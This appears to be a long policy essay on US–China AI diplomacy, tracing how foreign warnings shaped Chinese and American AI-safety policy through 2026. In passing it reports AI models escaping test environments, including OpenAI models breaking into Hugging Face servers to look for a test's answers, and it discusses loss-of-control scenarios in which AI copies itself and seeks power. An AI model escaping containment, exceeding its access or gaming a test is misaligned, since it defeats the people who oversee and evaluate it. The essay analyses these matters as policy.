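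| Chance that a working channel exists | At the start | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from trade | 30% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Attached to trade | 80% | 41% | 21% | 15% |
| Attached for one year, then separate | 80% | 52% | 42% | 38% |

With these invented numbers, attaching the channel to trade is better for about four years and worse after that. Different numbers would change when the switch happens, and if the truce were very secure, it might be decades away. The third row is highest because it combines an easier start with greater security later. It optimistically assumes that the governments can move the channel without losing it.

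A second danger is that governments will withhold safety measures to use them as bargaining chips. If a government can get tariff relief in return for reporting AI accidents, it has a reason to stop reporting them without a concession, and to hold back any other precaution it might trade later. The 2026 summits offer no clear example of this, perhaps because the measures were too small to win much in return. Governments would be more tempted to withhold something like access to a laboratory's test results. The hawks in the worked example are a related problem, since a trade negotiation is where the other side would ask for semiconductor chips.

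In November, the AI discussion continued despite the new chip restrictions, which is mildly reassuring about small shocks. We can infer little from this about a large shock, such as the return of triple-digit tariffs. The truce is due to expire in January, so there may soon be better evidence.

### From a dialogue to a policy

Even if a deal wins domestic support, officials still have to carry out what the leaders agreed. Asia Society argues that both governments suffer from an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to make decisions, while those with that power lack the knowledge.

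Most of the US government's AI expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body under the Commerce Department. The leading American companies voluntarily let it test their models, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office have more authority but see AI risk mainly as a cybersecurity problem. The Treasury leads the dialogue with China, although it has traditionally had little to do with AI and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's staff is small.

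In China, at least as many agencies claim a role in AI policy as in the United States, including the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the foreign ministry and the security services. According to Asia Society, China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. CAISI has no obvious counterpart in Beijing. He Lifeng, like Bessent, is an economic official.

If a model at a Chinese company escaped its test environment and began attacking computers in the United States, the incident channel would work only if somebody at the company noticed and told the government. An official would then have to decide that this was an incident and get permission to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure. The message would have to reach an American who could understand it, judge whether it was true, and warn the owners of the computers. Each step needs an office with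 a duty to act, and the two governments have publicly named none. Warnings from the United States to China would be no more reliable, because the American government depends heavily on private companies to tell it what their models have done.

The planned exchange on testing faces a different problem. An executive order of June 2026 set up the first American framework for classified evaluation of frontier models, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The framework focuses on cyberattacks, and its benchmark is secret because publishing it could reveal what American agencies can do. American officials can hardly share it with a government they accuse of hacking American infrastructure, so Bessent's offer to exchange best practices on testing must refer to other kinds of testing or to a more limited exchange.

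The Geneva dialogue had no permanent offices behind it. Diplomats and White House staff ran the American side in 2024, and the channel disappeared after the change of administration. Asia Society attributes this primarily to the channel's reliance on generalists who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. The Trump administration might have dropped a Biden initiative however well it was staffed. But a permanent testing body on each side, with its own budget and regular contact with its counterpart, would at least have given someone a reason to object.

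Asia Society expects building anything durable to take at least one or two years, and suggests starting with the risk that AI helps someone make biological or nuclear weapons. The US Energy Department and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. The tests are secret, but the department and the company also developed a filter to detect dangerous nuclear requests and are sharing the method with other developers. China's AI safety framework lists the same dangers. Neither government should need a trade concession to discuss them, since both already want to keep such weapons away from third parties.

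## Has foreign influence changed the AI debate in Beijing?

China and the United States now have the beginnings of a channel for reporting AI incidents, but governments can share such a channel without worrying about the same risks. Many foreign warnings have reached China, so they could have influenced what Chinese officials worry about.

### What Chinese readers see of Western warnings

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He counts the Chinese Communist Party among those dangers, and he is one of the best-known supporters of American controls on chip exports to China. The next day AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the Chinese app WeChat, published an earnest summary of the essay and called him "gentle and elegant".

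*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays that predict AI far beyond human ability within a few years. The study is by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources found |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The US should stay ahead through a Manhattan Project for AI | 13 |
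| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang) | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario of a US–China race to superintelligence | More than 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and the defences against them | More than 20 |

The researcher estimates a total readership of over a million for "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. In 85% of the sources, or about 52, the writer took no position on the essay's claims. The researcher interprets this as serious and sympathetic engagement. That may be right, but technology sites also write neutral summaries of any foreign news that will draw readers. Some of the interest had little to do with safety. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave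 of coverage about a year after publication, when its author's hedge fund did well.

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but 43% of the sources (about 26) mentioned it. The share was 60% among sources on "AI 2027" and 18% among those on Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that left out the paragraph naming the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The researcher thinks editors and contributors made these changes themselves, because the originals are freely accessible in China and some writers did discuss the passages about China.

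The cuts may have helped the warnings spread. Putnam expected a foreign message to backfire when its audience sees the source as an adversary. The editors removed the lines that made Amodei look like an adversary, including his argument that the Party was itself a danger, but kept his argument that AI could escape human control.

None of this shows an effect on policy. The researcher looked only at sources that discussed the four essays, so the numbers don't measure how much attention AI safety gets compared with other subjects, and view counts don't show whether any of the viewers draft regulations. State-affiliated bodies hardly took part. The Paper, a state media outlet, picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

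### How a foreign debate could enter a Chinese rule

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has studied how China makes its AI regulations. According to AI Frontiers' summary of his research, Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow international debates about AI, digest them, and feed them into the regulatory process. On this account, foreigners don't need to lobby anyone in Beijing, because people in China already pick up the foreign ideas they can use.

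The academics are the easiest to identify. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and news reports. It describes professors as main channels for policy ideas in China, who bring leaders technical knowledge and news from abroad. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and signed two of the first three IDAIS statements, which Chinese and foreign scientists drafted together. Georgii Arbatov, who sat on the Palme commission and then advised Gorbachev, was in a similar position in Moscow.

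Foreign influence is easy to document in the safety commitments of Chinese AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds at which they would act. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed. That December, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium under the guidance of China's industry ministry, released commitments by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that these closely mirrored the Seoul text. The promises are similar in wording as well as subject.

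The promises were voluntary. According to Elmgren and colleagues, no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was uneven. A reader of their article called it misleading and pointed out that DeepSeek and other companies had published accounts of how they were carrying out the domestic version of the commitments. Even if accurate, those accounts are the companies' assessments of themselves.

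### From Bletchley to the Third Plenum

China's government signed its first warning of catastrophe from frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain had invited China despite fierce opposition. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics.

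The wording was foreign, but Beijing had already issued its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October, which called for AI to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. Signing at Bletchley also didn't require China to change any of its rules. The main effect was probably on the experts, who saw Britain and the United States each announce an AI safety institute, a government body for testing advanced models. Singer and colleagues found that some of these experts soon wanted one for China.

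In July 2024 the Party leadership set a goal of establishing an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" at its Third Plenum, which laid out economic and social plans for the next five years. Many foreign observers expected a Chinese safety institute to follow. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the text does not specify which risks the system should address. The document lists it alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explainer mentions jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The interpretation closest to the international view of AI safety came later, when a senior official from Jiangsu province wrote in the People's Daily calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

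A month before the plenum, Max Tegmark, an AI researcher based in the United States, spoke on a panel at a prestigious AI conference in Beijing, where several Chinese panellists warmed to the idea of a national safety institute. The timing is weak evidence of foreign influence, because a major Party decision takes longer than a month to draft and the supervision system in this one is not obviously the institute the panellists had in mind. Without a draft or an account from someone involved, the plenum's sentence about that system cannot be traced to a foreigner.

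### The regulator's scenario

The influence of foreign ideas is easier to see in an AI safety framework of September 2024, whose drafters worked under the direction of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) identifies it as the first such Chinese framework to include an explicit scenario for a future loss of control. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with people for control.

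Self-copying and power-seeking were also among the red lines that IDAIS scientists had drawn up in Beijing six months earlier and taken to senior officials. The overlap is weak evidence of borrowing, because both ideas were common in technical writing by then. If the chance of this overlap was 90% with borrowing and 60% without it, seeing the overlap should raise a 50% estimate of borrowing only to 60%. Self-awareness was not on the scientists' list, so the drafters must also have drawn on something else.

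The regulator released an expanded version in September 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. This is very close to what Western writers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The new version also contained a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

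The framework is guidance, but in May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that are closer to a rule. They cover AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at discovering, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities.

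Here the phrase seems to have taken on a more practical meaning. An agent that deletes a company's files and can't be stopped in time is a product defect, which a regulator could notice without any foreign influence. Open-source agent tools, including one nicknamed "Lobster", had become hugely popular in China in the first half of the year and had serious security holes. Their popularity and these flaws would have been reason enough for guidelines on agents.

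### A Chinese safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared in public at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its organisers were open about the foreign model. They described it on the registration page as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", and in their launch document they referred to the institutes other countries had set up. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, described it to foreign readers in the same way.

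It is a network of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state think tank CAICT. Canada, France and India had also built their equivalents out of existing bodies. The network spared the Chinese government from choosing among several groups that had been competing to become China's institute, some of which had websites that already claimed the title.

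China's incentive to set up an AI safety institute is clear from the timing. In November 2024 the American government convened the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten members, though some Chinese experts attended. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or Beijing had been slow to act. Either way, a country without an institute could not easily join, and China had an institute of its own three months later.

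CnAISDA did much less than its British and American counterparts. By October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, confirmed that it had government backing, but nobody had explained what that backing involved. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

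The launch document differs slightly between its English and Chinese versions. In English, the organisers propose "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. In Chinese, they propose to give early warning of such systems but do not mention thresholds. A threshold is a commitment of sorts, because someone can check whether a system has crossed it. The two names differ in a similar way, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

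Still, the body's experts have access to people in power, and two months after the launch the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. According to the official summary, Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership. The timing fits, but Chinese officials also prescribe monitoring, warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics, so the wording could have come from any competent ministry.

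### American warnings and the state security minister

Xi repeated the formula in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked for the same three systems and said that China must "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. *Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that he also wanted measures against loss of control to keep pace with the technology.

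The wording about human control has Chinese origins, although it resembles an IDAIS statement. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit and the first IDAIS meeting, a science ministry advisory body chaired by Xue Lan called for AI to always be under human control in a set of ethical norms.

A week after Xi's speech, *Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?* (Zhong 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, drew heavily on foreign events and thinkers. Zhong described how two OpenAI models had escaped from a test that month and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. He explained the danger using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, given in Shanghai the year before, of a 10 to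 20% chance of AI getting completely out of control, followed by the objections of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

Zhong's reliance on Bostrom and Hinton to explain the escape is a clear example of foreign influence. He concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. He also cited the escape as proof that the United States pays too little attention to safety and leaves AI to the market. He thought Europe regulated too strictly, and he did not want anyone to stop developing AI.

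American warnings about AI grew much louder in September. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes how this began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later, Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing frontier AI development. On 14 September, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that the Chinese government had dismissed his appeal while issuing warnings of its own.

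The most prominent of those warnings was by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in the internet regulator's magazine on 13 September. A summary appears in JRJ's *China's state security minister: AI development brings six major risks* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site. Chen's six risks are:

1. hostile forces using AI-generated propaganda against China's political system;
2. automated hacking of critical infrastructure;
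3. espionage and leaks of data;
4. countries with a lead in AI using it to hold others back;
5. strain on the law and on public order;
6. a change in the nature of war.

Chen's list of dangers does not include loss of control. Most of the dangers he names come from human enemies, often foreign ones, and his remedy is a stronger China. In the opening of his essay, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), he treats AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline.

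He did use foreign evidence, naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the models that had opened a new stage in cyberattacks. So he believed what American companies had published about how powerful their products were, and took it as a reason to guard against America. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented the essay to English readers as a call for orderly development in an important field of global competition.

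Chen's essay was probably not a reply to the American appeals, which were published only shortly before it. A minister's magazine article has to be reviewed by several people before it is published, and *Head of Chinese intelligence warns of AI risks* (Sizov, 2026) noted no sign of coordinated timing. If Chen wrote the essay before the appeals, he left out human extinction because it is not among his ministry's usual concerns, not because he had considered the American argument and rejected it.

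### An intelligence explosion in the Party's journal

Two months later the extinction argument appeared in *Qiushi* itself. In *How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and there might even be major risks to human survival.

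The Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, and officials read it to learn how the leadership explains its policies. Xi's speeches in the journal carry more authority than its signed articles, which carry more than commentaries on its website, like the one in July. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of reactions on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

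People disagree about what it signals. jacquesthibs notes that some may take it for the journal's own view, and that it contains no call to slow down. The rest of the essay supports the doubters. The passage on survival is one sentence in several pages about global governance, which mostly discuss the gap between rich and poor countries, slow negotiations, and unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. As a remedy, Qing Yuan advises starting with subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, an unlikely place to start for someone who expected an intelligence explosion soon.

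But the passage was deliberate. On 27 November the journal's website published a shorter version, Qiushi's *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The editors dropped the remedies but kept the warning about survival word for word. The warning is also consistent with the regulator's 2025 scenario and Xi's speech. The essay is therefore good evidence that the Party now lets its own writers treat human extinction by AI as a serious possibility, but much weaker evidence that the government will do anything about it. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. If a draft law gives companies duties concerning loss of control, the essay will look like an early sign of that policy.

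Readers also disagree about how to translate the essay's phrase *zhineng baofa*. It can be translated as "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. *Baofa* is used for volcanic eruptions and epidemics, while the word for a bomb exploding is *baozha*. Yu (2026), *Human existential risk and frontier AI research*, uses *baozha*. That column, published on a Chinese financial site in August, explained existential risk to general readers using the work of two Oxford institutes and "Situational Awareness". The danger to survival is the same in either translation, but the choice of word matters for tracing influence. *Baozha* would have pointed straight to the Western literature, whereas *baofa* could be a Chinese writer's own description of very fast progress. Qing Yuan names no foreign expert, laboratory or model, so the word is nearly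 the only evidence we have on whether the essay drew on foreign work.

### Four explanations that need no foreign persuasion

Beijing has wanted a leading part in governing AI since at least 2017, when the State Council announced that China would take an active part in it. This ambition explains CnAISDA rather well and partly explains the *Qiushi* essay. The essay praises the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026. A frightening sentence about AI supports the argument that the world needs such organisations because the worst risks cross every border and no country can deal with them alone. But a wish for standing gives Beijing a reason to speak about whatever other governments are discussing, so that wish would not have produced this language unless people abroad had already been discussing catastrophic risk.

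The Party also cares about control for its own sake. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, made between 2021 and 2023, dealt largely with keeping politically harmful content from the public. A government with that habit needs little persuading that technology should stay controllable. But censoring chatbots does not lead to the idea that machines might copy themselves and seek power, so the case for a foreign source is strongest for that idea.

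A third possibility is that incidents changed the debate. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. This and the OpenAI escape in July could explain Qing Yuan's remark about models breaking free, but not the frameworks of 2024 and 2025, which came earlier. Both incidents became known through foreigners, OpenAI in one case and British government testers in the other. Information from abroad may therefore have influenced the debate in 2026 even if nobody abroad persuaded anyone. A company's report of its own accident is also harder to dismiss than a campaigner's forecast.

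The fourth explanation is that Chinese scientists held these views already. Singer and colleagues date the concern to a small group in the late 2010s. Andrew Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* followed three other scientists' public comments over the years and found them sensible about the dangers but sometimes fuzzy, as if nobody had tested their views in the kind of argument found on LessWrong. If they had learned their opinions from the Western safety movement, they would probably repeat its arguments more exactly.

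Foreigners also invited these scientists to Bletchley, Ditchley and Venice, so domestic and foreign influence are hard to separate. According to Singer and colleagues, the scientists' appearances at such meetings made AI safety a legitimate subject in China, though one that came second to economic growth. This resembles Keck and Sikkink's boomerang, except that invitations were enough and nobody abroad had to put pressure on Beijing.

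The scientists have not persuaded everyone in Chinese AI. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that people in the field in China thought less than Americans did about an intelligence explosion and more about useful applications. By November 2026 some had begun to discuss self-improving AI openly, but they treated it as a goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the notion "a very plain idea".

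### Applying the five tests

| Step | Idea from abroad first? | Reached people with power? | Did they use it? | Did policy change? | Would domestic causes have sufficed? | Foreign influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Signed it | No | No | Clear, on words |
| Third Plenum, 2024 | Unclear | Probably | No trace | A goal | Probably | Not shown |
| Safety frameworks, 2024–25 | Yes, the scenario | Yes | Without naming a source | Guidance | For the concern, but hardly for the scenario | Likely |
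| Company commitments, 2024 | Yes | Yes, in an industry body | Closely copied | Voluntary promises | No | Clear |
| CnAISDA, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Openly | A new body with few functions | No | Clear, on form |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | One phrase, perhaps | Yes | Yes | Slight at most |
| Chen's essay, 2026 | American models, not warnings | Yes | As proof of a threat | No | Yes | Not as the Americans intended |
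| *Qiushi* essay, 2026 | Probably | Probably | Without naming a source | Not yet | Unclear | Likely, on ideas |

The judgments of foreign influence in the last column are most confident for the policies that required least. A signature, a set of voluntary promises and a network without a budget all have foreign models that anyone can look up. The agent guidelines place the most demands on companies, and a domestic cause is enough to explain them. One reason for this pattern is that Chinese officials have had little cause to hide a foreign model when they wanted recognition from foreigners, so influence on such policies leaves better evidence. But the pattern also suggests that foreigners have influenced the wording and form of Beijing's policies more than its priorities.

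China's case fits what Risse's theory predicted for a centralised state. Foreign scientists achieved little by addressing China at large and much more by working through a few experts whom the leadership listened to. Once the leadership had its own reasons to listen, only fifteen months passed between Bletchley and the launch in Paris. The leadership also chooses which foreign terms to adopt. Xi continued to say "AI" after Trump renamed it "super intelligence", although the foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the new term, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported.

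The campaign of September 2026 has so far achieved less than the quiet contacts of 2023 and 2024. It mainly demanded a slower pace, which Beijing refused. Anthropic also wanted independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed any, although its standards let developers commission outside assessments. The *Qiushi* essay, published two months after the campaign, warns of the outcome the campaign feared most, but the regulator had described nearly the same scenario a year before Coxon resigned.

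## Has foreign influence changed the AI debate in Washington?

If Risse is right about the United States, foreigners should find it easy to be heard in Congress about AI but hard to get a law passed. Two Chinese scientists were heard there on 29 April 2026, when Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator from Vermont who has twice run for president, put them on a panel at the Capitol about the existential risks of AI. No other event has brought foreign experts so directly into the American debate.

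### The panel

The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was streamed live online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The two Chinese guests joined by video at 7 a.m. their time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi is a member of that committee and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The other two speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

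Sanders had formed his opinions before he heard from any of them. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a ban on building AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules. His opening speech relied on other people's warnings, and foreign scientists would have been part of his case even if he had invited none. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their careers in Canada, and Andrew Yao in Beijing, according to the transcript that the newsletter Pekingnology published as *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

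Xue most directly attacked the idea of a race between the two countries, calling it an "inaccurate narrative". He said many of the leading companies are American or Chinese today, but a disruptive innovation could change that, as it has in other industries. He thought the real race was a worldwide one to build safe, reliable and useful models. He accepted that the two governments are rivals but proposed "safe zones" where they could still cooperate, for example on safety standards. His own institute's account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), later added detail to the proposal, listing mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk.

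Tegmark accepted that there was a race but argued that nobody could win it. If a superintelligent system cannot be controlled, the country that builds it first will lose control of it. He said that once security officials in both capitals understand this, each government will hold back for its own sake and will know that the other has the same reason to. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, which worked without trust between Washington and Moscow.

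The argument depends on officials believing that the winner of the race would lose control of the system. Officials who expect their own country to keep control will still see a reason to race. Tegmark thought officials would change their minds as the danger became better known, but he offered no evidence that security officials had begun to do so.

Krueger said that "what about China?" is one of the two responses he hears most often when he argues for slowing down. He replied that no American government had ever gone to Beijing, explained that AI could kill everyone, and proposed that both countries stop. Zeng said the least about the race. He warned against building dangerous AI for the sake of a "tech empire", and said that agreement among scientists was no longer enough without practical measures. He was also more hopeful than Krueger, because he thought a superintelligence might learn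 altruism from a kinder human society.

Zeng said that he and Xue had both backed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. When Sanders asked what China was doing about the risks, Xue described a government trying to balance innovation and safety. Nobody asked the Chinese guests whether their government would accept a ban. The audience learned that two well-connected Chinese scientists wanted to cooperate, but not what their government would give up in return.

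On 11 May, days before Trump's visit to Beijing, Sanders asked the two presidents for three things. According to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, they should:

1. let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour;
2. ensure that AI models are safe and effective;
3. make progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence.

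Sanders's use of the term "red lines" may reflect foreign influence. Chinese and Western scientists had used it in their 2024 Beijing statement, and Xue had signed two other statements from the same series. But campaigners had also used the term at the United Nations in 2025, so Sanders could have picked it up from many people.

The presidents agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Sanders told his panel he had read the previous week that AI safety would be on the agenda, so the agreement cannot be credited to him.

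### Did it persuade anyone?

Critics began attacking Sanders before anyone had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also objected. In a television interview, Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to a summary by Particle News.

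Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman quoted by Fox News, asked why China should be included when Americans discussed their AI, given how closely it guarded its own. China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had already moved to Singapore. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated, and would not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. In an editorial, The Washington Post called the senator's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

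Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported Sanders's answer on the day of the panel, which was that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together too. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all contact with China, and it became stronger once Bessent himself was negotiating with China about AI by September. It does not quite answer Harrigan, because a senator who invites two scientists has nothing to trade, while a president who meets Xi can ask for something in return. But a panel decides nothing, so the "seat at the table" gave China no power over American rules.

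None of these critics seems to have minded that Krueger teaches in Canada. Bessent's complaint about "foreign nationals" was in practice about Chinese nationals, as we would expect from Putnam's account of distrusted sources.

None of the published reactions came from someone who had changed sides. Crawford had long held his position. In July 2025, he warned that companies might soon achieve self-improving AI and said he wanted the United States to reach that threshold (House Intelligence Committee, 2025). Eight days before the panel, he and the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee described an "AI Arms Race" that China was trying to win by cheating and stealing (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Democratic senator Mark Warner had called the proposed ban on data centres "idiocy" the month before.

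The event was most likely to persuade conservatives who already feared AI. Tegmark said a "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition" had formed over the previous five months, so it had formed without the panel. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI tries to interest conservatives in AI safety, was a natural member of that coalition, but he kept his distance from the event's message. He told Axios, in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, that the American government must talk to China from a position of strength because the Communist Party is an adversary. He supported talks, but for reasons Xue would probably not have given.

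The panel therefore seems to have given each side more material for the case it was already making, though any influence on legislation would be hard to detect. Responsible Statecraft described the audience as largely congressional staff and progressive activists, and staff write the first drafts of bills. Something a staffer learned that evening might appear in a bill a year later without anyone having announced a change of mind.

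### From Paris to New Delhi

The Trump administration settled its general view of regulating AI before it attended any international meeting on AI. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, at the AI summit in Paris, the United States declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries, including China, signed. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and criticised European regulation.

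The order of events does not support the idea that the refusal was a backlash against foreign pressure. Whether a government signed the statement was also a poor indicator of its views on catastrophic risk. Britain refused to sign too, partly because it thought the statement didn't say enough about national security.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, presents other countries mostly as customers for American technology or as rivals. It describes many international efforts on AI as burdensome and directs officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also directs CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. CAISI is perhaps the best place to look for an older foreign influence. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced at the time of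 the Bletchley summit, a few days after Britain announced its own institute. Britain may have affected the timing and the name. But an American standards agency had already published guidance on managing AI risks, so the Biden administration did not need a British example to assign that agency the work.

In February 2026, the United States endorsed the closing declaration of the New Delhi summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley, along with China and more than 80 other countries. This marked little change in the American position, since the declaration was voluntary and very general, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

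At these three steps, American officials either rejected the foreign proposals put to them or accepted a version that did not require them to do anything.

### The order that Trump shelved and then signed

The administration's first substantial move towards testing frontier models followed the appearance of an American model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. In May the White House had an executive order on frontier AI ready, but Trump pulled it at the last minute. He had signed it by early June. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credits the order's revival to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had led the attempts to stop the order.

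The order's voluntary testing scheme focuses on cyberattacks, which helps to identify what prompted it. If the government had taken its ideas from Bletchley or the Beijing red lines, the order would probably have mentioned loss of control, or at least biological weapons. Early access to models that can hack solves a problem Washington had just experienced. Dave Kasten, one of the policy specialists Transformer quoted, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it.

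A foreign explanation is possible in principle, because the Beijing summit took place in mid-May. Bessent was about to become the negotiator asking China to test its models, which would have been awkward if his own government had no regular way to test American ones. He could have made this argument to Trump, but that does not appear in any public account of the dispute. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who thought the order a mistake, called it a win for the "safety contingent" inside the administration and a loss for Sacks's wing. The other reactions in Transformer's survey were also about American companies and officials.

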